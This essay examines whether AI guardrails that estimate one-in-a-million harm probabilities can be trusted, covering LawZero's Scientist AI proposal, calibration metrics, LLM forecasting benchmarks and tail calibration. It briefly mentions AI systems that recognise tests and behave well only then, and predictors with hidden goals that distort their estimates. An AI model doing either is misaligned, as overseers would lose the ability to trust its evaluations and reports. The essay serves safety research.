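# Can learned estimates of small probabilities of harm be trusted? Calibration, formal guarantees and Bayesian methods

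## Systems that estimate the probability of harm

In AI safety, a guardrail is a component that checks what an AI system is about to do and stops it if the risk looks too high. Many guardrails are simple filters. A more ambitious kind uses a learned model to estimate the harm probability of each proposed action or output, meaning the probability that it leads, in its context, to an event that people have specified in advance as harmful. The guardrail blocks anything whose estimated harm probability is above a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero are working on a system of this sort. The worst harms should be very rare on any one occasion, so the threshold has to be tiny, perhaps one in a million, and it is far from obvious that a learned model's estimates can be trusted when the probabilities are that small.

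### From proposal to decision

An AI agent proposes an action, such as running code, sending an email or moving money. A second model, the predictor, uses the action and its context to estimate the probability p that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if p is greater than the threshold c and allows it otherwise. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar guardrail. In the paper's toy experiments, the agent can choose only among the actions the guardrail allows, and the episode ends if it allows none.

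Answering a question also counts as an action. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the statement a 55% chance of being true. Before showing the user that figure, the system estimates a 30% chance that releasing it will cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. That is much too high, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead. The decision is harder when the threshold is tiny and the true risk is close to it.

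In these designs, people must also decide what counts as harm. They describe it as a yes-or-no event, possibly in ordinary language, and the predictor only estimates how likely that event is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the choice of event "an important and very difficult normative question" and do not answer it.

### A million actions a day

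Consider a guardrail that screens a million actions a day with c = 10^-6, and let q be the true harm probability of an action. Suppose first that the estimates are right, so that p = q for every action. Then every action that gets through has a q of at most 10^-6. The expected number of harms per day is the sum of q over those actions, which is at most 1,000,000 × 10^-6 = 1. In practice it should be much lower, since most of what an agent does, such as reading a file, carries far less risk than that.

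If the true risks are 100 times the estimates, an action with p just under the threshold has a q of nearly 10^-4. The guardrail still allows it, and the ceiling rises to 100 harms a day. Nobody could detect this error from the guardrail's output alone, because it returns the same numbers and blocks the same actions as before. If the estimates are instead 100 times too high, the guardrail is less useful because it blocks every action whose true risk is above 10^-8.

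*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures for a language model. A million queries a day, each with a 10^-6 chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A footnote in the paper rounds this to 1, using an approximation that works only when the expected number is well below one. At 100 expected harms a day, a day with none is practically impossible. The paper also notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion actions, the threshold of one in a million would allow up to 1,000 expected harms, even with perfect estimates.

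### Three probabilities that people confuse

"The probability of harm from AI" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may be worth little for another.

The probability of harm can mean how often a model gives a harmful output when someone samples from it. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues define this quantity as the probability that a judge, in their case another model, labels a random output to a fixed prompt harmful. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available safety-trained models, without trying to bypass that training. When they took the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For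 Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3%, a single request, to 17.9%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies much the same quantity, which it calls "elicitation probability", and uses it to forecast failures that appear only at the scale of real deployment. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on this probability.

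A guardrail for agents needs the probability that a particular action causes harm in the world. A judge that labels a text harmful has read only the text, but whether a paragraph about toxins leads to a death also depends on who reads it, what equipment they have and whether anybody notices in time. A command that looks innocent can do more damage than a page of alarming text if it deletes the wrong database. Anyone with enough computing time can sample a model a million times and count the harmful outputs, whereas an action in its actual circumstances happens only once. The estimate therefore has to rely on a model of how the world works, and checking it against counts means grouping the action with others that seem similar.

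*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports human forecasts of AI catastrophe from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts help explain why people want guardrails, but they are judgements about a whole course of history, so a guardrail cannot compare them with c, and they cannot be used to check whether its estimates are right.

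### What a probability of one in a million means

A probability of 10^-6 is commonly read either as a frequency, meaning that the event happens in one out of a million similar cases, or as a degree of belief. The frequency reading leaves open which cases count as similar. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the belief reading with a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, so the 50% describes the person's ignorance and the bets they would accept. Several fields model opinion with subjective probabilities and treat learning as updating them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The two readings can coexist. The Alignment Forum's entry on *probability theory* describes a view developed by the philosopher David Lewis in which objective chance is a special case within the belief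 reading.

For a guardrail, it is natural to use both kinds of probability. The true probability q is a chance or a frequency, which nobody knows exactly, and the estimate p is the predictor's degree of belief. Bengio and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish the probabilities that govern the world from those that an ideal reasoner would reach with the available data, and they train the predictor to approximate the ideal reasoner's probabilities.

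The same probability can reflect either chance or ignorance. A fair coin comes up heads half the time, and studying it further won't improve the forecast. For a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, the forecast should also be 50% before anyone has looked at it, but one look shows how it will land. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and that more data or computation could reduce it.

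Suppose the guardrail allows a million actions of one kind, each with p = 10^-6. The actions may fail at random once in a million times, in which case about one of them will cause harm. Or they may all be safe unless some unlikely theory, with a probability of 10^-6, is true, in which case they all cause harm. There will then almost certainly be no harm, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million harms. Both p and the expected number of harms are the same in the two cases, but a safety engineer would treat them very differently, and would want to know which kind of uncertainty p reflects.

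### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

Small probabilities are easier to compare by their odds or log-odds than by subtraction. The difference between 10^-6 and 10^-4 is only about 0.0001, but in a system used a million times a day it is the difference between one harm a day and a hundred. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and a probability of 0.99 has odds of 99. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about −9.2 for 10^-4 and about −13.8 for 10^-6. Multiplying a small probability by 100 adds roughly 4.6 to its log-odds, however small the probability is.

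LawZero's current design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. This differs slightly from the rule p > c because it ignores risk that would exist anyway and measures the added risk proportionally. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 10^-9 to 10^-8 raises the log-odds by about 2.3, and so does one that raises the probability from 10^-5 to 10^-4, although the second adds ten thousand times as much expected harm. The design also puts a floor under the probabilities, since the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, and a floor above 10^-8 would hide the smaller rise. The plain threshold c is easier to reason about because it translates directly into harms per day.

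Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose a kitchen has a fire on one evening in 1,000, the smoke alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire, and burnt toast sets it off on 2% of evenings without one. Out of 100,000 evenings, 100 have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 95 of those. The other 99,900 have no fire, and the alarm sounds on 1,998 of them. So when the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire is 95/(95 + 1,998), or about 4.5%. This is about 45 times the probability before the alarm sounded, but burnt toast is still the more likely cause.

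The one in 1,000 is the prior probability and the 4.5% is the posterior. In symbols:

P(fire | alarm) = P(alarm | fire) × P(fire) / P(alarm)

The rule is simpler in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how probable the evidence is with and without a fire, here 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. In log-odds the multiplication becomes addition: −6.9 + 3.9 = −3.0. If an equally good alarm in the hall also sounded, it would add another 3.9 and bring the probability of a fire to about 69%. But this holds only if the two alarms err independently. Smoke from the same toast may well reach both, and adding 3.9 twice would then make the estimate too high.

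A Bayesian predictor weighs theories, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how observations, and harm, come about. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the data D arrive, its posterior weight is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ), the prior times the probability of the data under that theory. Bengio and colleagues used such weights in 2024 to derive an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

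### Who wants this, and why

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and founded LawZero in 2025. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the organisation has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. His case for guardrails starts from the weakness of testing before release, which his *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes as a spot check. Tests can reveal problems, but passing them proves little, because real conditions may differ, attackers may try things the testers did not, and an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave well. He would rather evaluate the risk case by case, while the system is running. He also hopes that safety will improve with computing power, as the risk estimates get closer to the ideal Bayesian ones.

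In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose using a "Scientist AI" as the predictor. This system would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and it would check the actions of less trustworthy agents.

The idea belongs to a broader family of proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI systems with three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. A guardrail fits this scheme if its theories serve as the world model and its definition of harm as the specification. The paper aims for the kind of assurance that engineers give for aircraft and nuclear plants, with numbers that a society could write into law. It gives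 the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more achievable than it is, because AI systems often cause harm through what people do, and no theory predicts people's behavior as well as mechanics predicts the behavior of bridges.

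David Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme he led there, which aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme changed course because general AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund specialised ones for the purpose. By May 2026, Ammann judged in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now mainly funds tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

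LawZero has kept to the original aim. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its research director Iulian Serban expects the Scientist AI to examine what other AI systems do and block actions that may cause harm. The formal argument behind this expectation addresses a narrower problem, the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals and distorts its answers to serve them. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from errors that occur because the predictor had too little data or computing power. A predictor with no hidden goals could still estimate the risk of an action at one in a million and be wrong by a factor of 100.

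## What calibration means, and how calibrated language models are

A single outcome reveals little about whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, nobody can call the forecast wrong. Over many forecasts, though, people can compare the stated probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration then means that

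P(Y = 1 | estimate = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster issues. For a guardrail, Y = 1 stands for harm, so one in a million of the actions with an estimate of 10^-6 should cause harm.

This condition is weaker than p = q for every action, but it is enough to keep the guardrail that screens a million actions a day to at most one expected harm a day. If the guardrail is calibrated, every group of allowed actions with the same estimate has a harm rate of at most 10^-6.

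### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster who says "20%" every morning in a town where it rains on 20% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A guardrail can be useless in the same way. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions are dangerous, with q = 10^-3, and the other 999,900 are nearly harmless, with q = 10^-9. Together they cause about 0.1 harms a day, or 10^-7 per action. A predictor that outputs 10^-7 for every action is calibrated, but 10^-7 is below the threshold, so the guardrail never blocks anything. A predictor that distinguished the two kinds of action would block the 100 dangerous ones and cut the expected harm about a hundredfold, to 0.001 a day. The constant predictor lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not.

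Errors can also cancel within a group of cases that share an estimate. Suppose all million actions get p = 10^-6, but the true probability is 10^-4 for 10,000 of them and zero for the rest. The average is exactly 10^-6, so the predictor is calibrated, even though its estimate is 100 times too low for every risky action and too high for all the others. This calibration depends on the mix of cases as much as on the predictor. If the agent's work changes and it starts proposing 100,000 of the risky actions a day, the guardrail will return the same estimates and allow, on average, ten harms a day instead of one. Some methods require calibration within many groups at once, which catches such errors if someone has chosen the right groups.

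### The Brier score and its three parts

The most common score for probability forecasts takes both calibration and resolution into account. The Brier score is the average of (p − Y)² over all the forecasts, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

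In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use his formula to study language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the event's frequency in that group. Confusingly, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

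Here are two forecasters over the same 100 days, 20 of them rainy:

| | Constant forecaster | Varied forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 20% on all 100 days | 10% on 80 days, 70% on 20 days |
| Rainy days | 20 of 100 | 4 of the 80, 16 of the 20 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.004 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.074 |

It rained on 5% of the days when the varied forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, and on 80% of the days when it gave a 70% chance. The reliability term is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.004, and the resolution term is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.090. This forecaster is miscalibrated in both groups, but its Brier score is still less than half the constant forecaster's because resolution lowers the score far more than miscalibration raises it.

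Calibration still matters, because a forecaster with a much worse Brier score can be the safer guide. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a case. One forecaster only ever says 0% or 100% and is wrong, say, 1% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.01. The other says two-thirds on three quarters of occasions, and the event happens on two-thirds of those. On the rest it says 0%, and the event never happens. This second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.17. If a gambler for whom losing everything would be infinitely bad follows the first forecaster, the gambler will stake the whole fortune every time and lose it on one occasion in a hundred. If the gambler follows the second, the estimate of two-thirds will lead the gambler to hedge. A guardrail is much more like the gambler than like somebody who wants a good average score, since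 one confident estimate of "no risk" can be enough to let a disaster through.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Language models rarely give the same probability often enough to check it, so researchers group nearby forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average forecast in that bin. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast.

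The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. With N forecasts in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency in bin b − average forecast in bin b|.

The ECE is the average gap in probability, so an ECE of 0.05 means the forecasts are off by five percentage points on average. The constant forecaster in the table has an ECE of 0, and the varied one has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Yang and colleagues equate the ECE with Murphy's reliability term in a footnote, but Murphy squares the gaps, so the varied forecaster has a reliability term of 0.004 rather than 0.06.

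Binning lets errors cancel again. Suppose half the forecasts in the lowest bin are 1%, for events that happen 3% of the time, and the other half are 9%, for events that happen 7% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 5%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE.

### How training changed the calibration of neural networks

Calibration became a prominent topic in deep learning in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, although older and smaller networks had been fairly well calibrated. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using data held out from training. This changes the network's confidence without changing how it ranks the possible answers.

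Language models at first looked better calibrated. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models judge their own answers. In this method, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, researchers ask the model whether its answer is true or false and take the probability it gives to the word "True" as its confidence.

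OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Before post-training, the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions closely matched how often they were correct. Afterwards the match was much worse. The way companies use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, plausibly explains this. As Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a justified answer, or a confident mistake from an admission of ignorance.

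### Do current models know when they are right?

Calibration varies widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested each model on 200 four-option questions and had it give the probability that each answer was correct. It measured calibration error with a version of the ECE that uses a smoothed curve instead of bins. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to the diagonal, with an error of 0.059. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a strong Brier score but a calibration error of 0.115, and the confidence of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

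*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) reports a harder test, with much worse results. A model chose open problems in geometric analysis, stated the probability that it would solve each, and then tried. Its stated probabilities for 87 problems averaged 61.7%, so it should have solved about 54, but it solved nine. If the outcomes were independent and the stated probabilities correct, the chance of nine or fewer would be about 10^-24. Independence is doubtful, since some of the solved problems were closely linked and were solved by the same argument, but no reasonable allowance for that would make the result consistent with the forecasts.

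The model's probabilities still contained information. When a solved and an unsolved problem are picked at random, the solved one has the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the model had some resolution but terrible calibration, the reverse of the forecaster who says 20% every day. Somebody with these results could correct the probabilities by shifting them all down, at least for similar problems. But nobody could have known how far to shift them before seeing the results, and a guardrail for severe harms would have to get the correction right with few harms to learn from.

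### Training with a scoring rule as the reward

If a reward for correct answers makes models overconfident, a natural remedy is to reward calibration as well. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer together with its confidence p, and set the reward to

C − (p − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score.

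One might worry that the model would cheat by giving answers that are sure to be wrong with a confidence of zero, since that makes its calibration perfect. A little algebra shows that this does not pay. Let q be the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is q minus the expected Brier score, which simplifies to

q² − (p − q)².

For any given answer, the best p is q. The expected reward is then q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. This does not hold for some other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, which subtracts −log p after a correct answer and −log(1 − p) after a wrong one, has no upper limit on the penalty. Under this score, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it can get exactly 0 by giving a deliberately nonsensical answer with p = 0. A guardrail's predictor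 cannot choose which event to forecast, so it can be trained on the logarithmic score without this problem. That score also gives a far larger penalty for a confident miss.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. With the usual reward, accuracy was 63.0% and the ECE was 0.37. With the Brier term added, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. For a model trained on mathematics, the Brier term reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

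The results were weaker on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model from the first experiment had an average ECE of 0.21. This was much better than the 0.46 of the model trained with the usual reward, or the 0.40 of the original model before any of this training, but its stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The proof covers what a model would do if it earned the highest possible expected reward on its training questions. It gives no assurance about other questions, and an AI agent is always likely to propose kinds of actions that weren't in the training data.

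One can also leave the model as it is and correct its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to everything, which works badly if the error differs between subjects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, for direct forecasts on four sets of questions and found an ECE of 15% on a set about the future of AI and 22% on a set from the forecasting site Metaculus. They attribute some of the overconfidence to double counting, which happens when several retrieved documents repeat the same fact and the model treats them as independent evidence.

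Dai and colleagues train a second, smaller model to make the correction. It takes the question and the first model's forecast, and returns a distribution over the probability of the event. The average of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. They found that they could not learn the width from outcomes alone. Each event happens only once, and a narrow distribution around 60% gives it the same chance of happening as a wide one with the same average, as with the fair coin and the trick coin. So they also train on human forecasts, which makes the distribution narrow where people agreed and wide where they did not. The corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated than those from the older methods. But people can agree and all be wrong, and there are no human forecasts for most of the actions that a guardrail would check.

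### Forecasts of real events

A guardrail has to predict events in the world, which differs from judging whether one's own answers are correct. An answer to a mathematics problem is already right or wrong, so all the uncertainty about it is epistemic, whereas a forecast of an election or a football match also involves chance.

The most detailed calibration figures come from Prophet Arena, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. It takes live questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, with 72,136 yes-or-no questions between them. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news reports, found by one search system, along with the current market prices, and had to give a probability for each question. The table shows some of the results, with the market's own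 prices treated as a forecaster:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

By this measure, the stronger models were very well calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) puts the ECE of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, at about 0.03 to 0.05, and several of the models were in that range. However, the models had help from market prices, and copying those prices would have given a Brier score of 0.187. In a smaller test on 100 events, models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither.

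The wording of the question also mattered a little. Yang and colleagues asked five models how likely an event was to happen and, separately, how likely it was not to happen. Averaging the first probability with one minus the second improved calibration for four of the five, which suggests that the models leaned towards "yes". A guardrail developer could run the same check by asking how likely an action is to cause harm and, separately, how likely it is to cause none.

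Without news or prices, models do much worse. Li and colleagues gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On events after the models' training data ended, four versions of Claude had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, which is only slightly worse. Such a forecaster has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term, and the models' advantage of 0.024 to 0.033 equals their resolution minus their miscalibration. The newer Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse than Opus 4.1. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports a similarly weak result on 300 Kalshi questions, with a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5.

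Comparisons between language models and the best human forecasters have changed quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models recent news summaries and 464 questions from Metaculus. The best model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. This was better than the 0.149 of a human crowd in an earlier study, but the crowd had faced different questions, and Lu found that a group of experts still did significantly better than the models. When Lu had o3 write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, its score worsened to 0.199, although it had the same news. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger also found that superforecasters outperformed the models in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

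*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to newer questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a comparison without that weakness, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. This difference is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points.

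These results measure accuracy and do not settle how calibrated the newest systems are, because two forecasters can reach the same score with different amounts of reliability and resolution. But a forecaster with badly miscalibrated probabilities would probably not match the best humans, so the results are encouraging about calibration for probabilities in the ordinary range.

This skill may not carry over to the questions a guardrail has to answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if A happens, will B?" A guardrail's questions always take this form, such as "if the agent runs this command, will it cause harm?" Experts told Alexander that AI systems were probably still behind the top humans on conditional questions.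 He also reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. AI did solve one. This doesn't by itself show poor calibration, since events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander gives it as one example of a habit of underestimating AI progress, and repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

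### Putting a risk into words

An operator may read a sentence such as "harm is very unlikely" instead of seeing the number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4, choose such phrases sensibly. They simulated a prediction system's output by drawing 100 samples from each of 100 probability distributions. The models then picked one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe the likelihood, and another to describe how certain the prediction was. The scenarios ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations.

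The models mostly gave the same description when they saw the same input again, but their descriptions matched the numbers poorly, especially for uncertainty. Changing only the scenario could change the phrase. When the researchers supplied the likelihood and uncertainty directly, instead of having the models infer them from samples, the scenario had less influence, but the match remained poor. In this study, "calibration" means that a model keeps its phrases in order, for example by not using "likely" for a lower probability than "unlikely". A model could do that perfectly while attaching every phrase to the wrong range of numbers. The results are therefore a reason for caution about explanations written by models, but they provide little evidence about the estimates themselves.

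### How small the probabilities were

The forecasts in these studies are mostly a long way from one in a million. In the study of risk wording, none of the 100 distributions had its most likely value below 5%. The others can be harder to judge, because wide bins and overall averages do not show how many forecasts were below 5% or 1%:

| Study | Size of the test | What it distinguishes at the low end |
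|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 72,136 questions | One bin for everything from 0 to 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 3,000 questions | Average scores, with no separate result for small probabilities |
| Lu | 464 questions | Average scores by model and subject |
| *ConfidenceBench* | 200 questions per model | Whole percentages, with 25% for a random guess |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | 87 problems | Five bins for the whole range |
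| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | 100 distributions | Nothing centred below 5% |

Even if 1% had been the correct forecast for all 464 of Lu's questions, we would expect fewer than five of the events to happen. The smallest nonzero probability a model can state in *ConfidenceBench* is 1%, which is 10,000 times the guardrail's threshold.

Prophet Arena comes closest to having useful data. It has about 53 questions per event, and many events are contests with a long list of possible winners, so it probably contains thousands of forecasts below 5%. Yang and colleagues note that extreme forecasts were common and that o3, the best-calibrated model, was almost always right about them. But "almost always right" in a bin from 0 to 10% could mean that one event in 50 happened or one in 5,000. Every estimate that matters to a guardrail with a threshold of c = 10^-6 would fall in that bin, which is 100,000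 times as wide as c.

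## Why ordinary calibration tests miss errors about rare events

Narrower bins would solve only part of the problem, because the usual scores depend on the difference between the true and stated probabilities. For rare events, that difference is tiny even when the estimate is badly wrong.

### A hundredfold error that hardly affects the score

Suppose each of the guardrail's million daily actions has a true harm probability of q = 10^-4 but an estimated probability of p = 10^-6. No estimate is above c, so the guardrail allows every action. Its estimates imply an average of one harm a day, but the actual average is 100.

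This error barely changes the Brier score. It adds (p − q)², or about 10^-8, to an unavoidable q(1 − q), or about 10^-4, so correcting the estimates would improve the score by only one part in 10,000. Saying 50% when the true probability is 51% adds 10^-4 on a single question, as much as 10,000 of these hundredfold errors. The expected calibration error also barely changes, because the gap between estimate and frequency is only 0.0001. The best-calibrated model on Prophet Arena had a calibration error 300 times as large.

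The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Its expected penalty is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 4.6 × 10^-4 − 1.0 × 10^-4 = 3.6 × 10^-4 nats,

where a nat is the unit of the score when it uses natural logarithms. This is 36,000 times the Brier penalty, but still less than twice what the forecaster would pay for saying 50% instead of 51%. On the guardrail's own actions, the error would raise the average log score from about 0.0010 to 0.0014. That is a large change in proportion, but a developer who sees 0.0014 has no way of knowing that 0.0010 was possible.

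Both scores also penalize underestimates less than overestimates by the same factor. When the true probability q is 10^-4, an estimate of 10^-2 gets a Brier penalty 10,000 times as large as an estimate of 10^-6 does, and a log penalty 26 times as large. So a developer who uses these scores to compare two imperfect predictors may well pick the one that understates the danger.

Relative error, q/p, is the error that matters for a guardrail, because the limit on expected harms is proportional to it. An absolute error of 10^-4 makes no practical difference to a 30% forecast of rain, but it is a hundred times the guardrail's threshold.

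Reweighting the bins does not fix this by itself. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (2025) gives every bin the same weight, because weighting by the number of forecasts would let dry weather dominate the result. But its bins are evenly spaced, so they are as uninformative near 10^-6 as Prophet Arena's. Bins that each cover a factor of ten would be more useful.

### Tail calibration

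Weather forecasters have a similar problem with extreme rainfall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose a form of calibration that applies specifically to extremes. They consider forecasts that give a probability for every possible amount of rain. For a high threshold t, such as 15 mm, they compute the occurrence ratio:

(number of days with more than t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of more than t).

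For a tail-calibrated forecaster, this ratio approaches 1 as t rises towards the largest possible amount. A ratio of 100 would mean such days are 100 times as common as the forecasts imply.

Tail calibration also requires the forecaster to be right about severity, meaning how far the rain exceeds t when it does. Suppose the forecasts imply that half of the days above 15 mm will also be above 20 mm. Then about half of them should be, and the same should hold for every other fraction. In symbols, if F(y) is the forecast probability of at most y, then

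(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

should be evenly spread between 0 and 1 on the days when the actual amount Y exceeds t. Both conditions are necessary. If a forecaster's probabilities above t are all ten times too low, the factor of ten cancels in the severity formula and only the occurrence ratio reveals the error. Conversely, a forecaster can be right about how often extremes happen but expect them on the wrong days, in which case the severity condition fails.

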